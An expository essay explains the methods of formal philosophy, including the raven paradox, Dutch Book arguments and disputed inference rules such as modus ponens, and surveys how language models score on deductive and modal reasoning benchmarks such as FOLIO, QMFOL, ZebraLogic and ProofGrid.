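# How well AI does formal philosophy, and what that shows about philosophical judgment

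## Formal philosophy and the kinds of checking it allows

Formal philosophy uses the tools of mathematics, especially logic and probability theory, to study philosophical questions. Most of these questions are old, such as what follows from what, when a belief is justified, and what it is rational to do. Formal philosophers restate such a question precisely enough for proof or calculation, then work out the consequences.

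Three branches account for most of this work. Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. A typical question is whether, if every event has a cause, there must be a single cause of every event. (There need not be, since each event could have its own cause.) Formal epistemology applies mathematics to knowledge and belief. One question might be how much seeing one black raven should raise a person's confidence that all ravens are black. Decision theory is about choice when the outcome is uncertain. A typical question is whether a rational person may choose a certain sum over a gamble with a higher average payoff.

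In *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2019) describe formal epistemology as representing beliefs and desires mathematically and then looking for the laws that govern them, much as a biologist models two competing populations. They open the handbook with two contrasting mottoes. Hannes Leitgeb holds that philosophical progress needs mathematical methods, while Saul Kripke holds that "there is no mathematical substitute for philosophy".

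### The basic terms

A *formal system* is a precisely defined language with stated axioms and rules of inference. Elementary logic is a formal system, and one of its rules lets you write down "B" once you have "if A then B" and "A".

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. A *sound* argument is a valid one whose premises are in fact true, for instance: all tigers are mammals, no mammals are birds, so no tigers are birds. The same article offers a similar argument as sound, in which no mammals have scales and so no tigers do. That argument is valid but unsound because pangolins are mammals with scales, which logic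 alone can't establish.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A set of credences is *coherent* if it follows the rules of probability, so this person's credence in a dry day should be 0.2. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as reducing to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, before a fair die is rolled, the credence in a high number (4, 5 or 6) is 1/2. Someone who then learns that the roll was even rules out 1, 3 and 5, gives 2, 4 and 6 a credence of 1/3 each, and so has a credence of 2/3 in a high number.

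*Expected utility* is an average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, with each value weighted by how probable the outcome is if one chooses the act:

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o, given A) × U(o)

Here U(o), the utility of the outcome, is a number representing how good or how preferred the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

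### Five steps from question to answer

A piece of formal philosophy usually has five steps, though authors seldom label them: stating the question, choosing a formal model, translating the question into the model, deriving a result, and interpreting the result as an answer. Philosophers of science describe the use of mathematics in physics similarly. Writing on physical laws, Bueno and a co-author (2019) describe three stages: immersing the structure of a physical domain in a mathematical one, drawing inferences there, and interpreting the outcome physically.

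The raven paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* treats at length, is short enough to show all five steps. It seems obvious that a generalization gains support from its instances, so that black ravens support "all ravens are black". But this sentence is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a red shirt is an instance of the second sentence. The question is whether a red shirt therefore supports "all ravens are black", and stating that question was already an achievement of the philosophers who first found the puzzle.

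The next step is to choose a model. A common choice is to represent an investigator by her credences and to say that evidence supports a hypothesis exactly when it raises the hypothesis's probability. The example then has to be translated into the model. Let H be the hypothesis that all ravens are black, N the claim that some object in view is not black, and M the claim that it is not a raven. The evidence from the red shirt is then "M and N", and the question is whether p(H | M and N), the probability of H given M and N, is higher than p(H). Two of the investigator's background beliefs also matter and need translating: (i) given that an object is not black, it is very probably not a raven, so p(M | N) is close to 1; and (ii) the truth of H makes no difference to how probable it is that the object is not black, so p(N | H) = p(N).

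Now the derivation. If all ravens are black, whatever is not black is not a raven, and so p(M and N | H) is the same as p(N | H), which by (ii) is p(N). Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, then yields

p(H | M and N) = p(H) / p(M | N)

By (i) the divisor is a little below 1. If it is 0.9999, seeing the shirt multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by about 1.0001. The last step is to translate this result back into English. A red shirt does support the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but so little that people take it for no support at all. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum proposed this solution in 1940, and it remains the most popular.

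### What kind of check each step admits

The fourth step can be checked most strictly. *The Formalization of Arguments* (Michels 2020) explains one of the two standard accounts of logical consequence, on which a conclusion follows if it can be proved from the premises alone in a stated calculus. Each line of such a proof must be a premise or come from earlier lines by a listed rule. Checking this is mechanical, so a machine can do it. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, check every step of a formal proof this way. Where the result is a number, as with the umbrella or the factor of 1.0001, redoing the calculation is enough.

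Translation into logic is less secure, because a proof assistant rejects ungrammatical formulas but cannot detect when a well-formed formula differs in meaning from the English sentence it is supposed to render. English sentences often have more than one logical form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could mean that the couple have gone to see some dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit, and different conclusions follow. Michels points out that some good inferences are not logically valid. "The ball is red, so the ball is coloured" depends on the meanings of "red" and "coloured", so a proof assistant will accept it only if someone adds the premise that red things are coloured, and it cannot check whether the speaker was relying on that premise. Competent logicians mostly agree on how to translate simple sentences,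 but a general criterion for good translation is harder to find. *Adequate Formalization*, by Baumgartner and Lampert, proposes one and concludes from it that logic can show the structure of informal arguments but cannot be used to judge whether they are valid.

A consistency test establishes less than a proof, but it applies to more questions because it needs no correct answer for comparison. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, which is to ask for the probability of A and, separately, for the probability of A and B together. The second must not exceed the first. One can test the assumptions that go into a model this way, and also the answers that come out of it, even where nobody knows the truth. Failure shows that at least one of the judgments is wrong, but not which. A pass shows little, since a person with a credence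 of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese and 0.01 that it is not is still coherent.

The usual check on the first and last steps is whether experts agree. Other philosophers can judge whether the question as stated is the one that puzzled people, and whether the final answer claims more than the derivation supports. In the raven case, a careful reader would object to the claim that red shirts *always* support the hypothesis, because the derivation used two assumptions about the investigator's beliefs. Expert agreement is evidence, but experts can share a mistake, and they disagree on many questions.

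There is no accepted way to check the choice of model. No proof shows that credences are the right way to represent an investigator, or that "support" means a rise in probability. Williamson (2018), in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, holds that only a better model displaces a model, and judging which is better involves many considerations at once. A single subject can include both questions that proof can settle and questions that it can't. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give the example of voting theory. Proof can settle whether a given set of axioms for voting rules is inconsistent, but not whether a formal definition faithfully captures an intuitive idea or which properties a voting rule ought to have.

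### Why a theorem settles only a conditional

A theorem in philosophy has the form "if these axioms hold, then so does this conclusion". A proof makes that conditional as secure as anything in mathematics, but leaves the axioms as doubtful as they were.

The raven result shows how much a conclusion can depend on its assumptions. Assumption (ii) is controversial, because if all ravens are black, one might expect fewer non-black things in the world. Later authors have replaced it with less dubious assumptions, but the result does not follow from the rules of probability alone. With other background beliefs, even a black raven can count against the hypothesis that all ravens are black. The statistician I. J. Good described such a case in 1967. Suppose there are either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,000 ravens, of which one is not black, and in both cases there are a million other things. Someone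 who thinks the two possibilities equally likely picks an object at random and finds a black raven. She should now strongly favour the second possibility, because black ravens are about ten times as common in it. Her credence that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. The mathematics is beyond dispute in both cases, and the results differ because the assumptions do.

The best-known argument for coherence, the Dutch Book argument, has the same structure. A Dutch Book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives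 the general argument three premises: that one's credences should fix the prices at which one is willing to bet, that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is then open to a sure loss, and that one should not be open to a sure loss. The conclusion is that credences should obey the rules of probability.

This argument is valid, and its second premise is a theorem. The first premise is open to an obvious objection, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of something and still reasonably refuse to bet on it at any price. Defenders have refined the premise in reply. Other critics doubt that losing money is the right sort of reason to change one's beliefs. Further proof of the second premise would not answer either objection.

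The theorem is still useful, because anyone who thinks that incoherent credences are sometimes fine has to say which of the other premises is false. But one philosopher can accept the axioms and therefore the conclusion, while another finds the conclusion incredible and therefore gives up an axiom, and the proof supports both inferences equally well.

Decision theory leaves the walker to supply her own utilities, and these can change the advice. If she values the outcomes at 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, their order stays the same, but the expected utility of leaving the umbrella becomes 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The rule of maximizing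 expected utility is also in dispute. It is the prevailing theory, but the encyclopedia's survey of its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities that are not precise numbers, and aversion to risk.

### Why the kind of check matters for AI

Developers train language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, most effectively on tasks where they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely on tasks with checkable answers, to write out long reasoning before they answer. By September 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues, these models had made rapid progress on coding and mathematics. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues wrote that models are still typically worse at tasks whose answers can't be verified empirically or mathematically,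 including what they call conceptual reasoning, the weighing of arguments where no verifiable answer is within reach. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found the judgment of AI agents significantly worse than that of human experts. METR also reported that agents are exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify, though its evidence for this rested partly on publicly reported anecdotes. Formal philosophy lies between the sciences, which can appeal to experiment or proof, and questions on which there is no agreed method. A single problem, such as the raven paradox, involves both a derivation and a choice of assumptions. Developers can train a model directly on derivations of this kind, but they have no answer key for the choice of assumptions.

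## Proofs and deductive puzzles

Derivation is the only step of formal philosophy that a machine can check line by line, so it is also the easiest to build tests for. Most of these tests take one of two forms. In the first, a language model receives premises and a candidate conclusion, and has to label the conclusion True, False or Unknown. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a conclusion as True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown if they entail neither. A conclusion can therefore be labelled True even when the premises are false.

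*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The premises list six types of wild turkey and state that Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" (the sixth type) is therefore True, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey.

The other common form is a puzzle with exactly one solution, and a model usually gets credit only if its whole solution is right. Guessing almost never solves a puzzle with thousands of possible arrangements, though it picks the right one of three labels a third of the time.

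### A puzzle worked in full

Knights and knaves puzzles are set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Researchers still use these puzzles to test language models, and they are one of the three benchmarks in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026). Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are of the same kind". There are four possible ways to assign knight or knave to A and B.

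| A | B | A: "B is a knave" | B: "we are of the same kind" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false, but a knight said it | true, and a knight said it | no |
| knight | knave | true, and a knight said it | false, and a knave said it | yes |
| knave | knight | false, and a knave said it | false, but a knight said it | no |
| knave | knave | true, but a knave said it | true, but a knave said it | no |

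The only remaining possibility is that A is a knight and B is a knave. There is also a shorter proof. If B is a knight, his statement is true, so A is the same kind, a knight. If B is a knave, his statement is false, so A is the other kind, again a knight. Either way A is a knight, so A's statement is true and B is a knave.

Checking every case is reliable, but the number of cases doubles with each new islander and reaches 1,024 with ten. Someone working by hand soon needs shortcuts like the one about A.

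### Reasoning in words or calling a solver

A language model can work through such a puzzle in words, with steps much like the ones above. Or it can translate the puzzle into formulas and pass them to a solver, a conventional program that searches for truth values that satisfy them. If "A" stands for "A is a knight" and "B" for "B is a knight", the two statements become "A if and only if not B" and "B if and only if (A if and only if B)". The solver then returns the only row of the table that satisfies both.

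Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, were two early systems that used solvers. Logic-LM translates a problem for one of several kinds of solver and can use the solver's error messages to correct the translation. LINC uses a theorem prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if". Schoelkopf and colleagues tested both systems with GPT-4. On its own, GPT-4 labelled 64.2 per cent of the test conclusions correctly after seeing eight examples, and 68.9 per cent when prompted to write out its steps. With LINC it labelled 73.1 per cent correctly, and with Logic-LM 78.1 per cent.

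Models reasoning in words failed mainly on long chains of inference. Schoelkopf and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers and found that in about 65 per cent of them the model had failed to construct the chain of reasoning at all. In another 25 per cent it had made a false step in the chain. The remaining errors came from complicated sentences and from common-sense shortcuts that the premises did not support.

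When a model translates a problem into formal logic for a solver, the failures come from the translation, because the solver's own steps are reliable. Around 93 per cent of GPT-4's translations were grammatical, but when the prompt contained no examples, the solver derived the right label from only 51.7 per cent of them. Training smaller models specifically to translate helps to some extent. The best such model in *LOGICPO* (2025) reached 61.52 per cent logical accuracy on the same benchmark.

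Some mistranslations are easy to detect. If the translation of the island puzzle leaves out A's statement, the solver finds two solutions, because B could then be either kind. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so a constraint must be missing. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, build this check into their system. When the solver finds several solutions or none, the system prompts the language model to revise its translation.

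But suppose the translation turns "B is a knave" into "B is a knight". The solver then finds exactly one solution, in which both are knights, and that solution is wrong. Counting solutions cannot reveal this error. Philosophical arguments are not guaranteed to have a unique solution, so counting cannot be used to check them at all, and someone has to compare the formulas with the sentences.

### Tests in first-order logic

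The FOLIO benchmark contains about 1,430 conclusions, each paired with one of 487 sets of premises. People with training in logic wrote the problems in ordinary English and as formulas, and a theorem prover confirmed that each conclusion's label followed from the formulas. The writers based some problems on random Wikipedia pages and built others by chaining several syllogisms into a template, which they filled in with everyday content. GPT-4 scored 75.43 per cent on the Wikipedia problems and 53.10 per cent on the chained ones, which need more steps.

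Schoelkopf and colleagues also tested people. Computer science students who knew first-order logic got 95.98 per cent right, while high-school and community-college students got 61.82 per cent. GPT-4, a 2023 model, therefore did about as well as people with no training in logic.

FOLIO is less useful for distinguishing between very good models because some of its labels are wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports several mislabelled problems. One of the errors probably came from a faulty formula for a premise, which the theorem prover could not detect. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) has since supplied verified annotations.

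QMFOL, the 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, avoids hand-labelling because the way each task is built determines its correct label. A program builds a chain of 5 to 20 rules, such as "every P is Q" and "every Q is R". It then adds conditions and alternatives, so that a rule might become "everything that is both P and S is Q or T". A language model turns the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, university life or mathematics. The sentences are then translated back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the label is still correct. Some tasks also contain up to 20 irrelevant rules. The results below, in per cent, cover 2,880 tasks.

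| Model | All tasks | Tasks labelled False | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.03 | 99.3 | 99.65 | 98.78 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.40 | 93.9 | 98.09 | 96.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.03 | 67.5 | 85.94 | 76.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 76.22 | 68.5 | 87.67 | 66.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.47 | 52.3 | 76.74 | 50.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.31 | 11.9 | 68.06 | 54.69 |

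The most telling comparison is between the two rows for GPT-5.4, which scored 37 points higher when it wrote out long reasoning before answering. Model size mattered less than one might expect. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, scored above 90 per cent with reasoning, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These tasks are narrow, however. QMFOL uses only properties of single things ("is a student") and no relations between things ("is taller than"). It also uses standard rules of inference, which are much less disputed than the rules for "might" and "ought".

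### Grid puzzles

In a grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle, the solver works out which person lives in which house and has which drink, hobby and so on. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three houses in a row. According to the clues, the milk drinker does not live in the second house, and the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. The first house has nothing to its left, so the milk drinker must live in the third and the cook in the second. Another clue identifies the milk drinker as Eric. Arnold does not live in the first house, so he must live in the second, which leaves the first for Peter.

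A grid with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways. That is 216 ways for three houses and three attributes, and about 1.4 × 10^17 for six of each. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0 per cent of all puzzles but only 42.5 per cent of the largest puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without reasoning training, solved 36.2 per cent overall and 1.0 per cent of the largest. Lin and colleagues called this decline the "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent limits. They also found that early versions of o1 wrote about ten times as much reasoning as ordinary models, and they recommended more work on longer reasoning.

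That advice has held up better than the claims of inherent limits. By June 2026, o3-mini had the top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard, at 91.7 per cent. That model dates from January 2025, so current models can probably do better.

Solvers gave weaker models a large advantage on deductive puzzles. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) compared GPT-4o, which wrote a program to solve each puzzle, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reasoned in words. GPT-4o solved 72.5 per cent of the 4 × 4 puzzles and Claude solved 10 per cent. *Logic.py* (2025) introduced a small formal language that a model uses to state the puzzle for a solver. The system by Skaisgiris and colleagues did better still, solving 97.9 per cent of ZebraLogic with Devstral Small 2, an open model of 24 billion parameters.

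Skaisgiris and colleagues then made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. Their system solved 84.75 per cent of these with the open model gpt-oss-20b, while the small models they tested in words solved between 0 and 1.25 per cent.

That comparison exaggerates the weakness of reasoning in words, because the models could write only a limited number of tokens (word fragments). On the larger puzzles, gpt-oss-20b reached the token limit every time without giving an answer, so a score near zero in such a test may show only that the model ran out of tokens. The limit also affected results with the solver. With roughly 4,000 tokens per call, gpt-oss-20b and the solver solved 33.5 per cent of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, but with roughly 30,000 they solved 94.17 per cent of a group of even bigger ones.

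### Written proofs

A model can reach a correct label or grid through faulty reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) therefore asks models for the proof itself. For example, given the premises "if p then q", "if q then r" and "not r", a model might have to prove "not p". It could assume p, derive q and then r, observe that r contradicts the third premise, and conclude "not p". A program checks each line against the rules and reports the first real error, but tolerates small slips of notation.

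Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check proofs for errors, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. The letters in the proofs have no assigned meaning, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on every task.

On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94. The same three models score within four points of one another on MATH 500, which marks only final answers. OpenAI advertised that o4-mini scored 99.5 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, yet it consistently finished in the bottom half on ProofGrid. On one of the harder proof-writing tasks it scored 6 per cent, while the related model o3 scored 22. Models that were good at finding answers were not reliably good at writing proofs, even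 in elementary logic.

Earlier results in mathematics were worse. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a manual analysis of 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5 per cent of the time, and for some other models of the period the figure was zero. Models have since improved. On ProofGrid, the gap between judging a proof correctly and justifying that judgment is smaller for the best models. *Beyond Correctness* likewise found that reasoning models produce more coherent steps than general models, even when their answers are about equally accurate.

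On ProofGrid, even the strongest models often write a proof containing a false step, and then reject that same step when they see it on its own. A test that marks only answers would miss this inconsistency. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that many models had a sound overall plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out.

Models are now near the ceiling on several deductive tests, but "ceiling" can mean two things. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish tests on which the top two or three models score around 95 per cent or more from tests on which most models score above 90 per cent. On QMFOL, the best models have reached the ceiling, but scores still differ among the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, came close to that point on the simpler ProofGrid task, and models have reached it on ZebraLogic with the help of a solver. The hardest ProofGrid tasks, which require tracking many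 constraints at once or building a proof from very small steps, were beyond every model tested as of April 2026.

### Recurring errors and whether they persist

People often judge an argument by its conclusion. The argument "all flowers need water; all roses need water; so all roses are flowers" sounds fine, and every sentence in it is true, but it is invalid. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. This is a syllogism, an argument with two premises about categories. Only 24 of the 256 possible forms of syllogism are valid. Psychologists call it a *content effect* when belief in the conclusion influences judgments of validity. Dasgupta and colleagues compared language models with human reasoners in 2022 and reported similar content effects in both, though their syllogism test had only 48 items.

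Content effects also appear in grid puzzles. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) compared puzzles whose solutions fit social stereotypes with neutral versions and versions that go against the stereotypes. At one puzzle size, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 59.52 per cent of the stereotypical puzzles, 51.39 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.08 per cent of the anti-stereotypical ones. All three versions require the same logical work, so the difference must come from the content.

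The effect persisted in 2026, when Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the topic even when the logical structure was identical. In one task, a premise was the false claim that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The right label was Unknown, because no premise defined a Mersenne number. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning switched on, answered True because it used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd. This would be a good inference in ordinary conversation, like the step from "red" to "coloured", but the task allowed only the stated premises.

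The strongest models make few such errors on these tasks. On the problems labelled Unknown, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort was right 99.0 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.8 per cent. These scores do not prove that the models are free of content effects, because QMFOL does not pair believable and unbelievable versions of the same argument. Its conclusions are also dull ones about food and animals. A philosopher checking an argument for a conclusion she finds repugnant would be more tempted to judge the argument by its conclusion.

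The evidence on negation is less direct. Most models do worse when the right label is False, meaning that the premises rule the conclusion out. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 recognized only 11.9 per cent of these cases and labelled nearly all the rest Unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, labelled 30 per cent of them Unknown. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason forwards from the premises and give up when they reach neither the conclusion nor a contradiction. They did not vary the number of negations, so the models may have difficulty refuting claims rather than handling the word "not". The problem has almost disappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.4 at high effort still mislabelled about 6 per cent of the False cases.

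Accuracy still falls as problems grow, but the decline now starts at larger sizes. Between the simplest and the most complex QMFOL tasks, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning lost 9 and 13 per cent in accuracy, while the top two models stayed about level. Irrelevant information also makes problems harder, as the table above shows for Qwen3-32B. When *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added five irrelevant clues to each grid puzzle, o3-mini solved only 42 per cent of the 4 × 5 puzzles. Adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by less than one point. The unsolved ProofGrid tasks suggest that the best models have a limit too, and length alone does not explain it, since those problems and their proofs fit on a few pages.

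### Machine mathematics in autumn 2026

AI has improved faster in mathematics than on any of these benchmarks. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is marked on final answers. In September 2025, according to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, the best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was GPT-5's 8.33 per cent. A year later the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include machine-checked proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs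 could contain errors. Most derivations in philosophy are much shorter, like the few lines of the raven result, and are unlikely to be the main obstacle for such a system. Not every model is at that level. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, reports from preliminary experiments that language models often struggle to write a rigorous proof when given only a theorem's formal statement.

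## Conditionals, possibility and obligation, where the rules of inference are disputed

Most tests of deduction rest on rules that few logicians dispute, but even some syllogisms are disputed. The argument "all hairy animals are mammals; all unicorns are hairy animals; so some unicorns are mammals" is valid in traditional, Aristotelian logic, where "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies that there are unicorns. In modern logic, the same sentence means only that nothing is a unicorn without being a hairy animal. This is true even if there are no unicorns, so the conclusion does not follow. Of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic.

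In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave language models 9,600 syllogisms of these 24 forms and marked the answers by both standards. GPT-5 accepted the 15 forms that are valid by the modern standard and rejected the other nine, so it scored 100 per cent by that standard and 62.5 per cent by the traditional one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 100 per cent by the traditional standard in English because it called every argument valid. Training in reasoning moved some models towards the modern standard. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B accepted about 85 per cent of the arguments without reasoning and 65 per cent with it, which is an improvement by the modern standard but a decline by the traditional one.

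With "if", "might", "must" and "ought" the disagreements go deeper, and whoever writes the answer key has to take a side.

### "If", and McGee's case against modus ponens

First-order logic uses the *material conditional*, on which "if p then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true. Almost all philosophers and linguists reject this as an account of the English "if". *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) reviews their reasons. One is that it gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that someone will toss a fair coin. The probability that it will land heads if tossed is 0.5. But the material conditional, "the coin is not tossed or it lands heads", has a probability of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

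The material conditional also allows the step from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p". But nobody would go from "if she has children, she doesn't have many" to "if she has many children, she has none". On the most popular alternative account, "if p then q" means that, within some range of possibilities, q holds in every one where p holds. Logicians disagree about how to fix that range.

*Modus ponens* is the rule that takes you from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". It looks as safe as any rule could be, but in 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that it can fail when q is itself a conditional. Holliday and colleagues illustrate the problem with a basketball tournament in which only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can still win:

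1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
2. The Warriors won't win.
3. So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

Suppose the Lakers have a 0.80 chance of winning, the Warriors 0.15 and the Celtics 0.05. The first premise is certain, because there are only three teams. The second has a probability of 0.85. The Lakers fail to win with probability 0.20, which includes the Celtics' 0.05, so the conclusion has a probability of 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. In a valid argument with one certain premise, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the other premise, but here it is much less probable.

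A defender of modus ponens can go back to reading "if" as the material conditional. The conclusion then means "the Lakers or the Celtics will win", which has a probability of 0.85, and the problem disappears. But hardly anyone believes this account of "if". Another defence is that the meaning of "if" shifts between the first premise and the conclusion. In the premise, the inner "if" covers only outcomes in which the Warriors lose, while in the conclusion it covers all outcomes. The argument would then only look like modus ponens, so it wouldn't be a counterexample to the rule. People who give this second defence agree with McGee that the conclusion is improbable and that no one should draw it from these premises. They disagree with him about whether the fault lies in the rule of inference or in the reading of the sentences.

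### "Must", and Yalcin's case against modus tollens

*Modus tollens* is the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". In 2012, the philosopher Seth Yalcin published a challenge to it that relies on words such as "must". These words are *epistemic* when they concern what someone's information rules in or out, as in "she must be home by now". Suppose the dog Fido is either inside or outside, and you have no idea which.

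1. If Fido is not inside, he must be outside.
2. It's not true that Fido must be outside (he might be inside).
3. So Fido is inside.

Both premises seem right, but the conclusion is only a guess. Here too, one can keep the rule by saying that "must" changes meaning between the premises. In the first, it depends on your information plus the supposition that Fido is not inside, while in the second it depends on your information alone.

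The rule for inferring "p" from "p or q" and "not q" has the same problem. It works for plain sentences, but "either Fido is inside or he must be outside" and "it's not true that he must be outside" do not seem to show that he is inside.

### Language models on "if", "might" and "probably"

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models on such inferences with yes-or-no questions. For example, if Chris finished a race if Alex did, and Chris did not finish, can we infer that Alex did not finish? They wrote 20 versions of each pattern of inference in ordinary words and 20 with invented words ("the flugel was blimmed") so that knowledge of the world could not help. They also reversed the order of the premises.

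The researchers first tested the models on inference patterns that logicians agree about. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With written reasoning, the best models reached around 90 per cent. Almost all the models made elementary mistakes about possibility, such as accepting an inference with the same form as "the keys might be upstairs, and they might be downstairs, so they might be both upstairs and downstairs".

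The most solid finding on the disputed patterns is that some models contradicted themselves, which is a mistake whoever is right about modus tollens. Many models accepted arguments of this form: if Mary came to the wedding, Sue must have come too; it is not true that Sue must have come; so Mary did not come. Some of the same models rejected the argument when the second premise was that Sue might not have come. But they also agreed that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent, so at least one of their answers was wrong. Holliday and colleagues suggest that these models recognized the form of modus tollens in the first version but not in the second. The corresponding inconsistency with "or" often remained when leading models answered all the relevant questions in a single conversation, and its frequency changed with the order of the questions.

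McGee's inference is harder to mark. The models that did best on the agreed patterns all accepted it when they answered directly, and most still accepted it at high rates when they wrote out their reasoning. Holliday and colleagues asked whether the conclusion must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. In the basketball case it isn't, unless one reads the "if" as the material conditional. Someone who thinks modus ponens has no exceptions might call accepting the inference correct, but because the question was about likelihood, the answer key depends much less on the disputed theory. They say they take no side on which patterns are valid, and they compared the models with human judgments reported in the literature, not with new human subjects.

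These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The closest later study, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), moves from "might" and "must" to "probably", so it extends the test rather than repeating it. It uses 14,320 questions built from 15 templates. In one template, the premise is that someone will probably be at a party, and the question is whether he might be there. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those where it was "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on this measure, because most leaned towards one answer whatever the question. The models were mainly open ones, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

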